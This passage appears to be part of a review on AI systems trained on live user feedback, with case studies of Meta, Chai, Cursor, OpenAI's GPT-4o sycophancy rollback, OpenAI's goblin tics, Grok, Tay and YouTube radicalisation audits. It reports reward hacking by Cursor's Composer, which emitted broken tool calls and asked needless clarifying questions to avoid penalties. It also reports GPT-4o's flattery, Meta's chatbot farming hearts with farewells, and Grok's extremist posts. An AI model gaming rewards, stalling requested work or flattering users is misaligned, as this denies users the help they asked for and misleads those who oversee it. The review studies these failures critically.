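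## Live chatbots and coding assistants trained on user signals

Several developers have trained chatbots or coding assistants on real users' reactions and published the results. Using feedback from real people removes the main objection to the laboratory studies. But the developers decided what to measure and publish, and outsiders cannot repeat a live test without access to the service.

### Companion chatbots trained for engagement

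Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company made these characters more engaging. The chatbot generated four candidates for each reply, and a reward model selected which one to send. The reward model was trained on logged conversations labelled with users' ordinary actions in the app, such as continuing to chat or pressing a button for a different reply.

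This selection lengthened conversations by up to 70%. In a 30-day A/B test on new users, the company compared three reward models with the same chatbot running without one:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

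Of the three signals, rewarding continued conversation lengthened chats the most but brought back the fewest users, possibly because people also keep typing when a reply is confusing or annoying. The test shows that the choice of signal affects retention, but it did not measure whether returning users were better off. The paper still has placeholders for a few minor results, so it was probably not checked closely before release.

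Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, looked for side effects of such signals. They used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, an early Meta chatbot, to train reward models that chose among 20 candidate replies. When the reward model favoured replies that people were likely to answer, the share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5% and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, perhaps because provoking people can get them to answer. When it favoured replies likely to receive a joyful answer of at least five words, those shares fell to 8.5% and 6%, and crowd workers preferred the new replies to the old ones. Pang and colleagues caution that a chatbot which avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as social injustice. They did not test the new versions with BlenderBot's users, so it is unknown how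 those users would have reacted.

### Meta's heart reactions

Meta later tested a similarly cheerful signal on a live service. People who use the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold on an answer and choose a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to earn more of these hearts:

1. They collected a million answers, 100,000 of which had received a heart. This share is far above the natural rate, so that the reward model would see enough examples. Answers without a heart counted as negative, although most users rarely give one.
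2. They trained a reward model to predict hearts from an answer and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. Given one answer with a heart and one without, it scores the one with a heart higher 85% of the time.
3. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, which separate reward models scored. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.
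4. They randomly assigned Meta AI users to the three versions and counted the hearts over at least a million prompts per version.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
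| Unnecessary refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase is 0.7% to 18.7%, but this calculation treats every prompt as independent. Because one user sends many prompts, the correct interval is probably wider and may include zero. The evidence for the larger increase is much stronger.

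Han and colleagues' figures show a decline in both helpfulness and safety, although the researchers state that they maintained both. The helpfulness model was trained on pairs of answers, so only the differences between its scores are meaningful. If Meta did not rescale the scores, a gap of 0.25 between the original version and the most heavily trained one implies that annotators would prefer the original's answer about 56% of the time. That loss is modest, but it affects ordinary requests, while hearts remain rare.

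The goodbyes came from a correlation in the training data. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Training on the reward model therefore made farewells more common, even where they made no sense. When a user typed gibberish, the version with a weight of 0.3 said goodbye, and said it again after each further message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

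Goodbyes alone explain little of the increase in hearts. If an extra 2.1% of messages had twice the usual chance of a heart, the total would rise by about 2%, not 28%. Tone probably explains more, since the answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their average length hardly changed.

Shorter conversations could also have raised the rate. If one conversation in 200 ends with a heart and conversations shrink from five prompts to four, the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.125% of prompts, a 25% increase with no more satisfied users. Han and colleagues report hearts per prompt, which cannot rule this out. Hearts per user would be a better measure.

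*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) analyses the general problem that users decide what to ask next after seeing a model's answers, so an A/B test compares two models on different prompts. In Li's example, two models each write a usable routine email 90% of the time, but one writes excellent emails more often and succeeds at 70% of difficult requests, compared with 30% for the other. Its excellent emails lead users to bring it more difficult requests, so its overall success rate is 81%, while the worse model's is 87%. A model could also improve its score by steering users towards easy requests. Li recommends reporting the mix of prompts and the results for each kind of task.

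In the Meta study's breakdown by use, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, so a shift towards subjects that attract more hearts cannot be the whole explanation. Users can easily mistake an agreeable answer for a good one in these conversations.

### What the hearts leave out

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help getting into an ex-partner's email account and the chatbot refuses. The refusal is right, but the user is unlikely to react with a heart, so the log records it the same way as a useless answer. The ex-partner benefits from the refusal but cannot react to it. A reward model trained on such data learns to score refusals low whether or not they are justified.

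Han and colleagues noticed this bias and tried to remove the misleading examples with a simple safety classifier, but it made little difference. They then relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias. However, the safety model scored only answers to prompts designed to elicit harm, while the heart model scored only answers to ordinary users' prompts. Safe behaviour therefore had to carry over from the harm-eliciting prompts to ordinary conversations, but in experiments by Williams and colleagues, safety examples from other kinds of conversation did little to prevent harm.

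The heart model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. The metrics they list for the three versions do not include sycophancy, the fault that OpenAI found in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

They chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using Meta AI. After adjusting for factors such as the number of prompts sent on the first day, people whose rate of giving hearts that day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active 8 to 14 days later. For someone with a 30% chance of returning, that would mean a chance of 31.6%. The link was slightly weaker for thumbs-ups, with 5% higher odds.

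Hearts therefore help predict who will return. But a chatbot that gets more hearts won't necessarily keep more users, because people who like the chatbot from the start probably give more hearts and also come back more often. Even if hearts did cause people to return, the live test raised the rate of hearts by only 0.028 percentage points, which, going by the same correlation, would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%. Chai's randomised test is better evidence about retention because it measured retention directly.

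Han and colleagues also suggest using the heart model outside training, alongside other checks, to block releases that would reduce hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But those versions had not been trained on predicted hearts, and the correlation may weaken once developers start selecting for a high score.

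### Cursor's continual retraining

Meta and Chai each report collecting user reactions, training on them and testing the resulting model. Neither reports retraining on reactions to that new model, though Chai planned to. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, repeats the cycle several times a day.

Cursor began training on user signals with Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 25%. Training should therefore teach Tab to show nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%.

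The training method uses a model's own recent behaviour to estimate how to improve it, so old logs lose their value after every update. Cursor therefore deploys each new version of Tab, its code-suggestion model, collects reactions and trains again, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions per programmer probably stayed about the same, and the benefit was fewer unwanted ones. Cursor cannot tell from the log how often programmers would have welcomed a suggestion that Tab withheld.

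Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor converts billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs standard tests to catch serious declines before deploying the new version.

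In Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Response delays also fell by 10.3%, which might partly explain the improvement in satisfaction. At Chai, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. Cursor's post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable such small differences are.

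### Two ways of avoiding a penalty

The same training also taught Composer to avoid penalties without doing better work. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so those examples could not receive a negative reward. As a result, Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

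Suppose, for illustration, that success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average, which is less than the 0 for a broken call. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples, so that they earn a lower reward than a genuine attempt.

Composer also began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it was not penalised for code it did not write. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not discourage them when the request was clear. Jackson and colleagues report that the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised.

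Tab's reward works in much the same way, since showing nothing earns 0 and avoids a likely penalty. The designers wanted this silence because the programmer had not asked for anything. But someone who gives Composer a task has asked for an edit, so an unnecessary question leaves the work undone. Unlike Composer, Meta's chatbot began to ask fewer questions, because users tended to give hearts at the end of conversations. Both changes depended on which responses the reward counted.

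### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training creates more opportunities for reward hacking, because any step between collecting data and calculating rewards can contain a loophole. But they argue that it also makes hacking harder to get away with, and they call each attempted hack "essentially a bug report". A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score, whereas real users object when the code doesn't work.

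Their two examples only partly support this. Monitoring revealed the excessive questions, and the post does not say that user complaints revealed either problem. While Cursor was discarding broken calls, users' annoyance at them could not affect the reward. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, and a loophole is a case where it does not.

Developers can also detect reward hacking in simulated training if they look for it. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that a later version of Composer trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. Cursor used automated monitoring tools to detect reward hacking on those tasks.

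In Meta's experiment, the version with the most obvious reward hacking received the most hearts from real users, so hearts did not reveal the problem. Han and colleagues found it by reading answers and counting phrases.

Cursor's argument is strongest where failure shows quickly. A program may crash or fail a test within minutes, and users usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. But some faults stay hidden. An edit that introduces a security hole could remain for months, and Cursor's measure would count it as a success.

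Personal advice is much harder to check. Someone who asks a chatbot about leaving a job to open a café might click the thumbs-up that afternoon and run out of money a year later, with no log connecting the two events. If they wanted encouragement, bad advice may please them more than good advice. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot learned to target such users even when they were a small minority.

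Users can expose a failure only if they notice it, connect it to the answer and react in a way the developer records, so the difference is not strictly between code and conversation. A cook can tell that a recipe is bad the same evening, while a subtle error in a financial model may never be discovered. Jackson and colleagues expect that as coding tasks grow longer, feedback will become less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. A company that gives advice could similarly ask people weeks later how things turned out. It would hear only from those who chose to reply, but their answers would reflect some of the consequences.

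### Learning from what users write next

A user's follow-up message often shows what was good or bad about an answer, which a heart or a click does not. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to train on such messages, using WildChat, the public record of ChatGPT conversations that Qiu and colleagues also studied. A language model classified 26.5% of users' messages as further attempts at the same request with some feedback, such as a correction or a demand for more detail, and only 1.25% as praise. Further attempts with feedback were thus about 265 times as common in WildChat as hearts were on Meta AI, although the two services have different users.

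One method turns a complaint into a training example. For example, if a user asks for statistics that the answer lacked, the model rewrites the answer to include some and is then trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. Another method summarises each user's past conversations in a short profile. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model given the profile picks the best and the worst for training.

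Ten people compared the new answers with those from the original model, a Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. They preferred the new answers 73% of the time for the rewriting method and 74% for the profile method. In an automated comparison with ChatGPT's original answers, the rewriting method raised the model's win rate by more than 22 percentage points when a reward model filtered out poor examples, but by only 2.5 points without filtering. Users' messages included harmful feedback and complaints that contradicted their own earlier requests. Training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount from ten users.

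According to the profiles, 84.5% of 5,000 WildChat users seemed to prefer a serious, professional tone and 4.9% a casual, friendly one, whereas training on hearts made Meta's chatbot more effusive. Differences between the two audiences may explain much of this contrast. But users give hearts to only a tiny share of messages, mostly in emotional or personal conversations, so training on hearts gives those conversations great influence over the tone that everyone gets.

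Training on follow-up messages can still reward sycophancy. If a user insists on a false claim, a rewrite that follows their feedback would endorse the claim. The filter might reject such a rewrite, but it is a reward model that takes the user's profile into account. Jin and colleagues did not test this case.

Jin and colleagues' experiment also did not complete a feedback loop, since no WildChat user saw the retrained model. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, they replaced its answers with new ones from Llama, so a user's complaint may concern a flaw that the replacement does not have. They expect large gains from applying the method continually to a deployed chatbot, where people might also give more feedback once they know that the model learns from it. Some would presumably use that knowledge to push the model towards answers that suit them.

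## Incidents in which a deployed chatbot's behaviour changed

Meta, Chai and Cursor deliberately changed their systems and measured the results. In several other cases, a chatbot's behaviour changed in ways its developer did not want, and the developer had to work out why afterwards. These incidents involve real products at full scale, but they have no control group, and most of the evidence about their causes comes from the companies responsible.

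### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two posts on the incident. The new version flattered people. The second post, published on 2 May, adds that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

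Users complained immediately. Late on Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. The edit reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Besides the changes to memory and data, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

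A reward can lose influence even if nobody alters it. Suppose that training compares a frank answer with a flattering one for the user who wants to open a café. The main reward prefers the frank answer, by 0.80 to 0.60, while the thumbs reward prefers the flattering one, by 0.90 to 0.50. The company gives the thumbs reward a quarter of the total weight. Separately, a memory feature makes the flattering answer seem more personal, which raises its main score by 0.10. With these invented figures, the totals are:

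| Version | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Thumbs reward added | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| Memory feature added | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| Both added | 0.725 | 0.750 |

The frank answer still scores higher after either change alone, so engineers who tested the changes separately might approve both. Together, the changes make the flattering answer score higher, and reinforcement learning then makes flattery more common. This matches OpenAI's account that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

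### Why the update passed its tests

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared prompts, with generally good results. None of the evaluations used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, already discouraged sycophancy. The company was also researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of its release process.

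The A/B test also looked favourable. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision.

For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI states that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees described a clearer warning than OpenAI's posts do, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if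 that discussion took place outside the formal test reports.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' approval. If users liked flattery, a flattering chatbot would score higher on both. As discussed earlier, daily return can reward dependence.

The favourable test is also compatible with the public backlash. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users had complained and the rest were satisfied, 500,000 people would still have complained. Flattery might also please users in a single answer but irritate them after several days. OpenAI's first post supports the second explanation, because in it the company blamed its focus on short-term feedback. Neither post gives A/B test figures that could show how much each effect contributed.

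### How certain OpenAI's diagnosis is

OpenAI did not single out any one change in its early assessment, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people inside the company reached a firmer conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, reached a similar view from outside OpenAI. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), he suggests that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, and that this reward was too easy to exploit. He thinks reinforcement learning with several rewards improves whichever is easiest to raise. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Someone planning a café has more reason to enjoy praise for the idea than a paid annotator does.

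Lambert argues that the release was a training and evaluation error. He rejects the suspicion that OpenAI intended the change and reversed it only because of the reaction. The tests OpenAI describes are consistent with his view, although they cannot show what people at the company intended.

OpenAI could measure how much each change contributed by training several versions, each with one change left out, but neither post reports such a comparison. The order of events shows that the new reward cannot account for all of ChatGPT's sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, before the April update introduced the thumbs reward. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which would include the restored one. OpenAI kept that version because reverting further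 would have sacrificed gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed only the most recent increase in sycophancy.

### What happened to GPT-4o and its tests

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testers more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates. In its first post, OpenAI also said it was changing how it used feedback, to favour long-term satisfaction. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2025) doubted there was an easy fix and described sycophancy as an industry-wide problem.

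GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety document for the release, reports significant advances in reducing sycophancy, and *GPT-5s are alive* quotes the results. On prepared prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests on live conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had failed to measure sycophancy in its A/B tests in April.

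OpenAI took these measurements itself, and a lower score can mean that flattery has become harder to recognise. *GPT-5s are alive* warns that training against obvious flattery could teach models to flatter in ways people don't notice. Filtering had a similar effect in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) says these users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

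Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. User signals can therefore influence later models through managers' decisions, even if no thumbs-up ratings enter the training data.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure is weak evidence of how many people would have preferred it, because free users could not select it and everyone else had to switch away from the default. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept it inside custom chatbots until 3 April, and outside developers could still use it.

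OpenAI also expanded its tests for related harms. In October 2025, it updated ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress, and the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* claims that the update reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. The *GPT-5.1 System Card* reports live measurements of emotional reliance alongside offline tests. The live measurements estimate how common a problem is and can detect changes in users' behaviour, while the offline tests use long, difficult conversations that come closer to a worst case. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of emotional reliance for users under 18, on which Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

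*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own published sycophancy audit, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. Each average covers roughly 4,000 automated investigations. The scores are not the percentage of everyday conversations that contain sycophancy, as the review notes.

Some users test chatbots informally. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who compared ChatGPT's releases, gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, or pretended to be someone else. These tests can reveal behaviour that a company does not measure, but users cannot tell from a few conversations whether a difference comes from a new version, random variation or stored memories.

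### Goblins in OpenAI's models

GPT-5.1 introduced a different unwanted habit, the frequent use of "goblin" and "gremlin". After the model launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the two words several times in its answers asked for them to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors, and the company was not yet alarmed.

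The increase in mentions of goblins became larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in responses from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

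The Nerdy prompt explained part of this. To look for other causes, OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with those words. During training, use of the words also increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. For example, if mentions doubled from 100 to 200 per 10,000 Nerdy answers, they might double from 1 to 2 per 10,000 others.

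OpenAI describes how the model's habit of using creature words could then reinforce itself. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain creature words, so the model uses those words more often. OpenAI then fine-tunes on some of the model's answers, which makes the words more likely still. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics.

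This cycle can continue without any user approving of the goblin mentions. OpenAI chose the reward and the model generated the examples, so the incident illustrates training on a system's own output. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, sampling answers at random limited how fast a model's habits grew. The Nerdy reward pushed the model towards creature words, and reusing its answers could carry that effect into later models.

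OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less frequent in GPT-5.4. Nerdy had accounted for two thirds of the mentions, so removing it could have caused a large drop even if the model itself had not changed. GPT-5.5 was never available with the Nerdy personality but still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, which is better evidence that the habit had spread. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the words while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding assistant, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words.

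The evidence that the reward favoured creature words is strong, because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks. It is less certain how much the reused answers contributed. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained the words, but the habit could also have spread directly from Nerdy training to other answers. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by training otherwise identical models with and without the creature examples, but its account describes no such experiment.

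Other companies' models also have verbal habits that users dislike. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* notes that Anthropic's release page for Opus 5.5 addresses complaints about jargon and opaque phrasing. Such complaints do not show that a feedback loop caused the habits.

### Grok and the posts it was answering

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on X. On 8 July 2025, it posted a series of extremist messages, including one quoted by PolitiFact that praised "camps and worse" as effective.

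Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally reintroduced old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. According to xAI, one instruction encouraged Grok to speak bluntly even if that offended people who are politically correct. The update was live for 16 hours. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown* quotes xAI as saying that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, and reports that the flawed code left Grok easily influenced by posts on X, including hateful ones.

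If xAI's explanation is right, users' posts changed Grok's answers as part of its input, without retraining, and Grok's instructions made it follow those posts more closely. A feedback loop could still form within a thread, because Grok's reply might encourage more extreme posts that then influence its next reply. xAI's explanation requires only that Grok read hateful posts people had already written, so it does not establish that such a loop occurred.

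The timing is consistent with xAI's account. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific is 3 p.m. Pacific, or 6 p.m. Eastern, and PolitiFact reports that at around that time Grok posted that the earlier messages were an error by "an earlier model iteration". That contradicts xAI, which blamed the instructions and not the model. Grok's post is poor evidence about the cause, because a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation of its own behaviour without any record of what engineers changed.

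xAI's account may still be incomplete. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* points out that xAI publishes its system prompts but reveals little about its training data or alignment methods. Musk had also said he wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts". The old instructions might have triggered the behaviour while earlier training determined how extreme it became. Running the same model on the same posts, with and without those instructions, would help to separate the two influences, but an outsider would need the July version of the model and the discarded code.

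Two other Grok incidents from 2025 also involved changes that did not depend on retraining. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in conversations, and xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that X users noticed first. Their reactions helped expose the problem but did not cause it.

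In July 2025, users and independent testers found that Grok 4 often looked up Musk's posts before answering questions on sensitive topics. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI changed the system prompt and said it was also working on a fix to the model. Because Grok found the posts by searching, a new post could affect its next answer without Grok being trained on that post.

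### What Tay learned from its users

Tay, a Microsoft chatbot designed to imitate a young American woman, joined Twitter in March 2016 and soon began posting racist and sexist messages. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports that internet trolls had corrupted it and that Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills".

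That explanation covers who provoked Tay but not how their messages changed its answers. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting other people's messages and later generated offensive ones of its own. Repeating a message requires no learning. A chatbot that copies an insult on request may lack a filter, but its answers to other people need not change.

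The messages Tay composed itself could indicate learning, but Tay may instead have responded to abusive text in the current conversation, as Grok did in xAI's account, or drawn on offensive material it had before the release. If Tay had stored what the trolls taught it, its replies to people who had never provoked it should also have become more abusive. Microsoft could have tested this by comparing Tay's replies to the same polite messages before and after the attack, with none of the abusive conversations in its input. Without that kind of evidence, the number of offensive posts cannot show how much Tay learned.

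Microsoft promised not to bring Tay back until it could better anticipate malicious intent. Screening for malice would not have prevented the GPT-4o incident, because the people who clicked the thumbs-up may simply have liked the answer, without intending any harm.

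## Audits and usage records of systems in service

Few researchers can run an A/B test on YouTube, or compare a chatbot's training answers as OpenAI did to trace its chatbot's references to goblins. To study a service they do not control, researchers can audit it or analyse records of its use. In an audit, people or automated accounts follow a set plan for using the service and record what it shows them. Usage records, such as browsing histories, public comments and chat logs, show what people did without a researcher's instructions.

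An audit can record everything a system shows an account. If a sidebar lists 20 videos, the auditor sees all of them, whereas a browsing history contains only the one the person clicked. But the auditor decides what each account watches, so the results do not show how many real viewers would take the same path. An automated account also has no preferences or beliefs, so an auditor can test whether watching a hundred political videos changes the recommendations, but not whether it changes what a person believes. Usage records come from people whose preferences can change, but each click depends on both what the person wanted and what the system offered.

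Audits of YouTube have produced different results. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) describes two audits that used accounts with no viewing history. In one, about 5% of recommendation paths led from moderate to extreme channels, and in the other 16% did. The paper argues that such audits probably underestimate the problem, because an account with no history never sets off the feedback loop that real viewers experience. Its remedy is to train each account by having it watch videos first. The recommendations then respond to a viewing history, though the researchers still choose the videos in it.

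### Commenters who moved to more extreme channels

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues combined an audit with usage records to study whether YouTube draws people towards the far right. They sorted 349 channels into four groups: large media channels, the Intellectual Dark Web (academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects), the Alt-lite (right-wing activists who deny being white supremacists) and the openly white-supremacist Alt-right. They then collected 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from these channels and treated commenting on Alt-right videos as a sign of radicalisation.

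Of the people who in 2017 had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos, researchers could still track 619,501 in 2018. That year, 12% of these commented on at least one Alt-right video, compared with 3.6% of people who had started with the media channels. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the two milder groups.

Comments are an imperfect record of viewing, since someone may watch a channel for years before writing one. They seem to signal approval, as only 5 of the 900 comments that the researchers read criticised the video. A more serious difficulty is that people also moved the other way. Among those who started with Alt-right channels in 2017 and could still be found in 2018, 45% commented on Alt-lite videos. That is higher than the 12% rate of movement towards the Alt-right, but Alt-lite videos had ten times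 as many views, so people were far more likely to come across them. In absolute numbers, over three times as many people moved towards the Alt-right as moved from it to the two milder groups, but neither comparison shows why they moved.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million YouTube recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who follows five in a row. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the simulated viewer came across an Alt-right channel in about 4% of runs when following suggestions of related channels. When following suggested videos, the viewer did so in about 0.05% of runs, even though the simulation ignored the many suggestions that led outside the 349 channels. Because none of the recommendations were personalised, the researchers made no strong claim about the recommender and said their work gave little insight into why people moved.

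### What browsing records show

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the desktop browsing histories of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. It labelled 974 political channels and grouped viewers each month by what they mostly watched. The far-right group made up about 0.05% of users and did not grow, although far-right videos rose from 0.17% to 0.30% of all viewing time. Viewing of "anti-woke" channels, a category that includes much of the Intellectual Dark Web, rose from 0.31% to 1.02%.

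They then looked for three signs that recommendations were responsible:

- If YouTube created the interest, its far-right viewers might not seek similar material elsewhere. In fact, they were three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites.
- If recommendations brought people to far-right videos, most views should follow directly from another YouTube video. Only 36% did, while 41% followed from a page outside YouTube. For left-leaning videos, 40% followed from another video.
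- If the recommender pushed people further as they watched, far-right videos should be more common late in a long session. They were slightly more common at the start.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewers' existing preferences explain the records better than the recommender's influence does. The second test is weaker than it looks because the 36% excludes YouTube's homepage, which also displays recommendations. With the homepage included, the figures are 44% for far-right videos and 51% for left-leaning ones. The far-right figure is still not unusually high, but recommendations could have played a role in nearly half of far-right views. The third test can detect changes only within a single session, so it would miss a taste that grew over several months. It also cannot detect a change in the 80% of sessions that consisted of a single video.

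The researchers also doubt that anti-woke channels act as a gateway to far-right ones. In an average month, 2% of the anti-woke group moved to the far-right group, while 6% of the far-right group moved to the anti-woke one. But the anti-woke group was larger and growing. If it had three times as many members as the far-right group, equal numbers would have moved in each direction.

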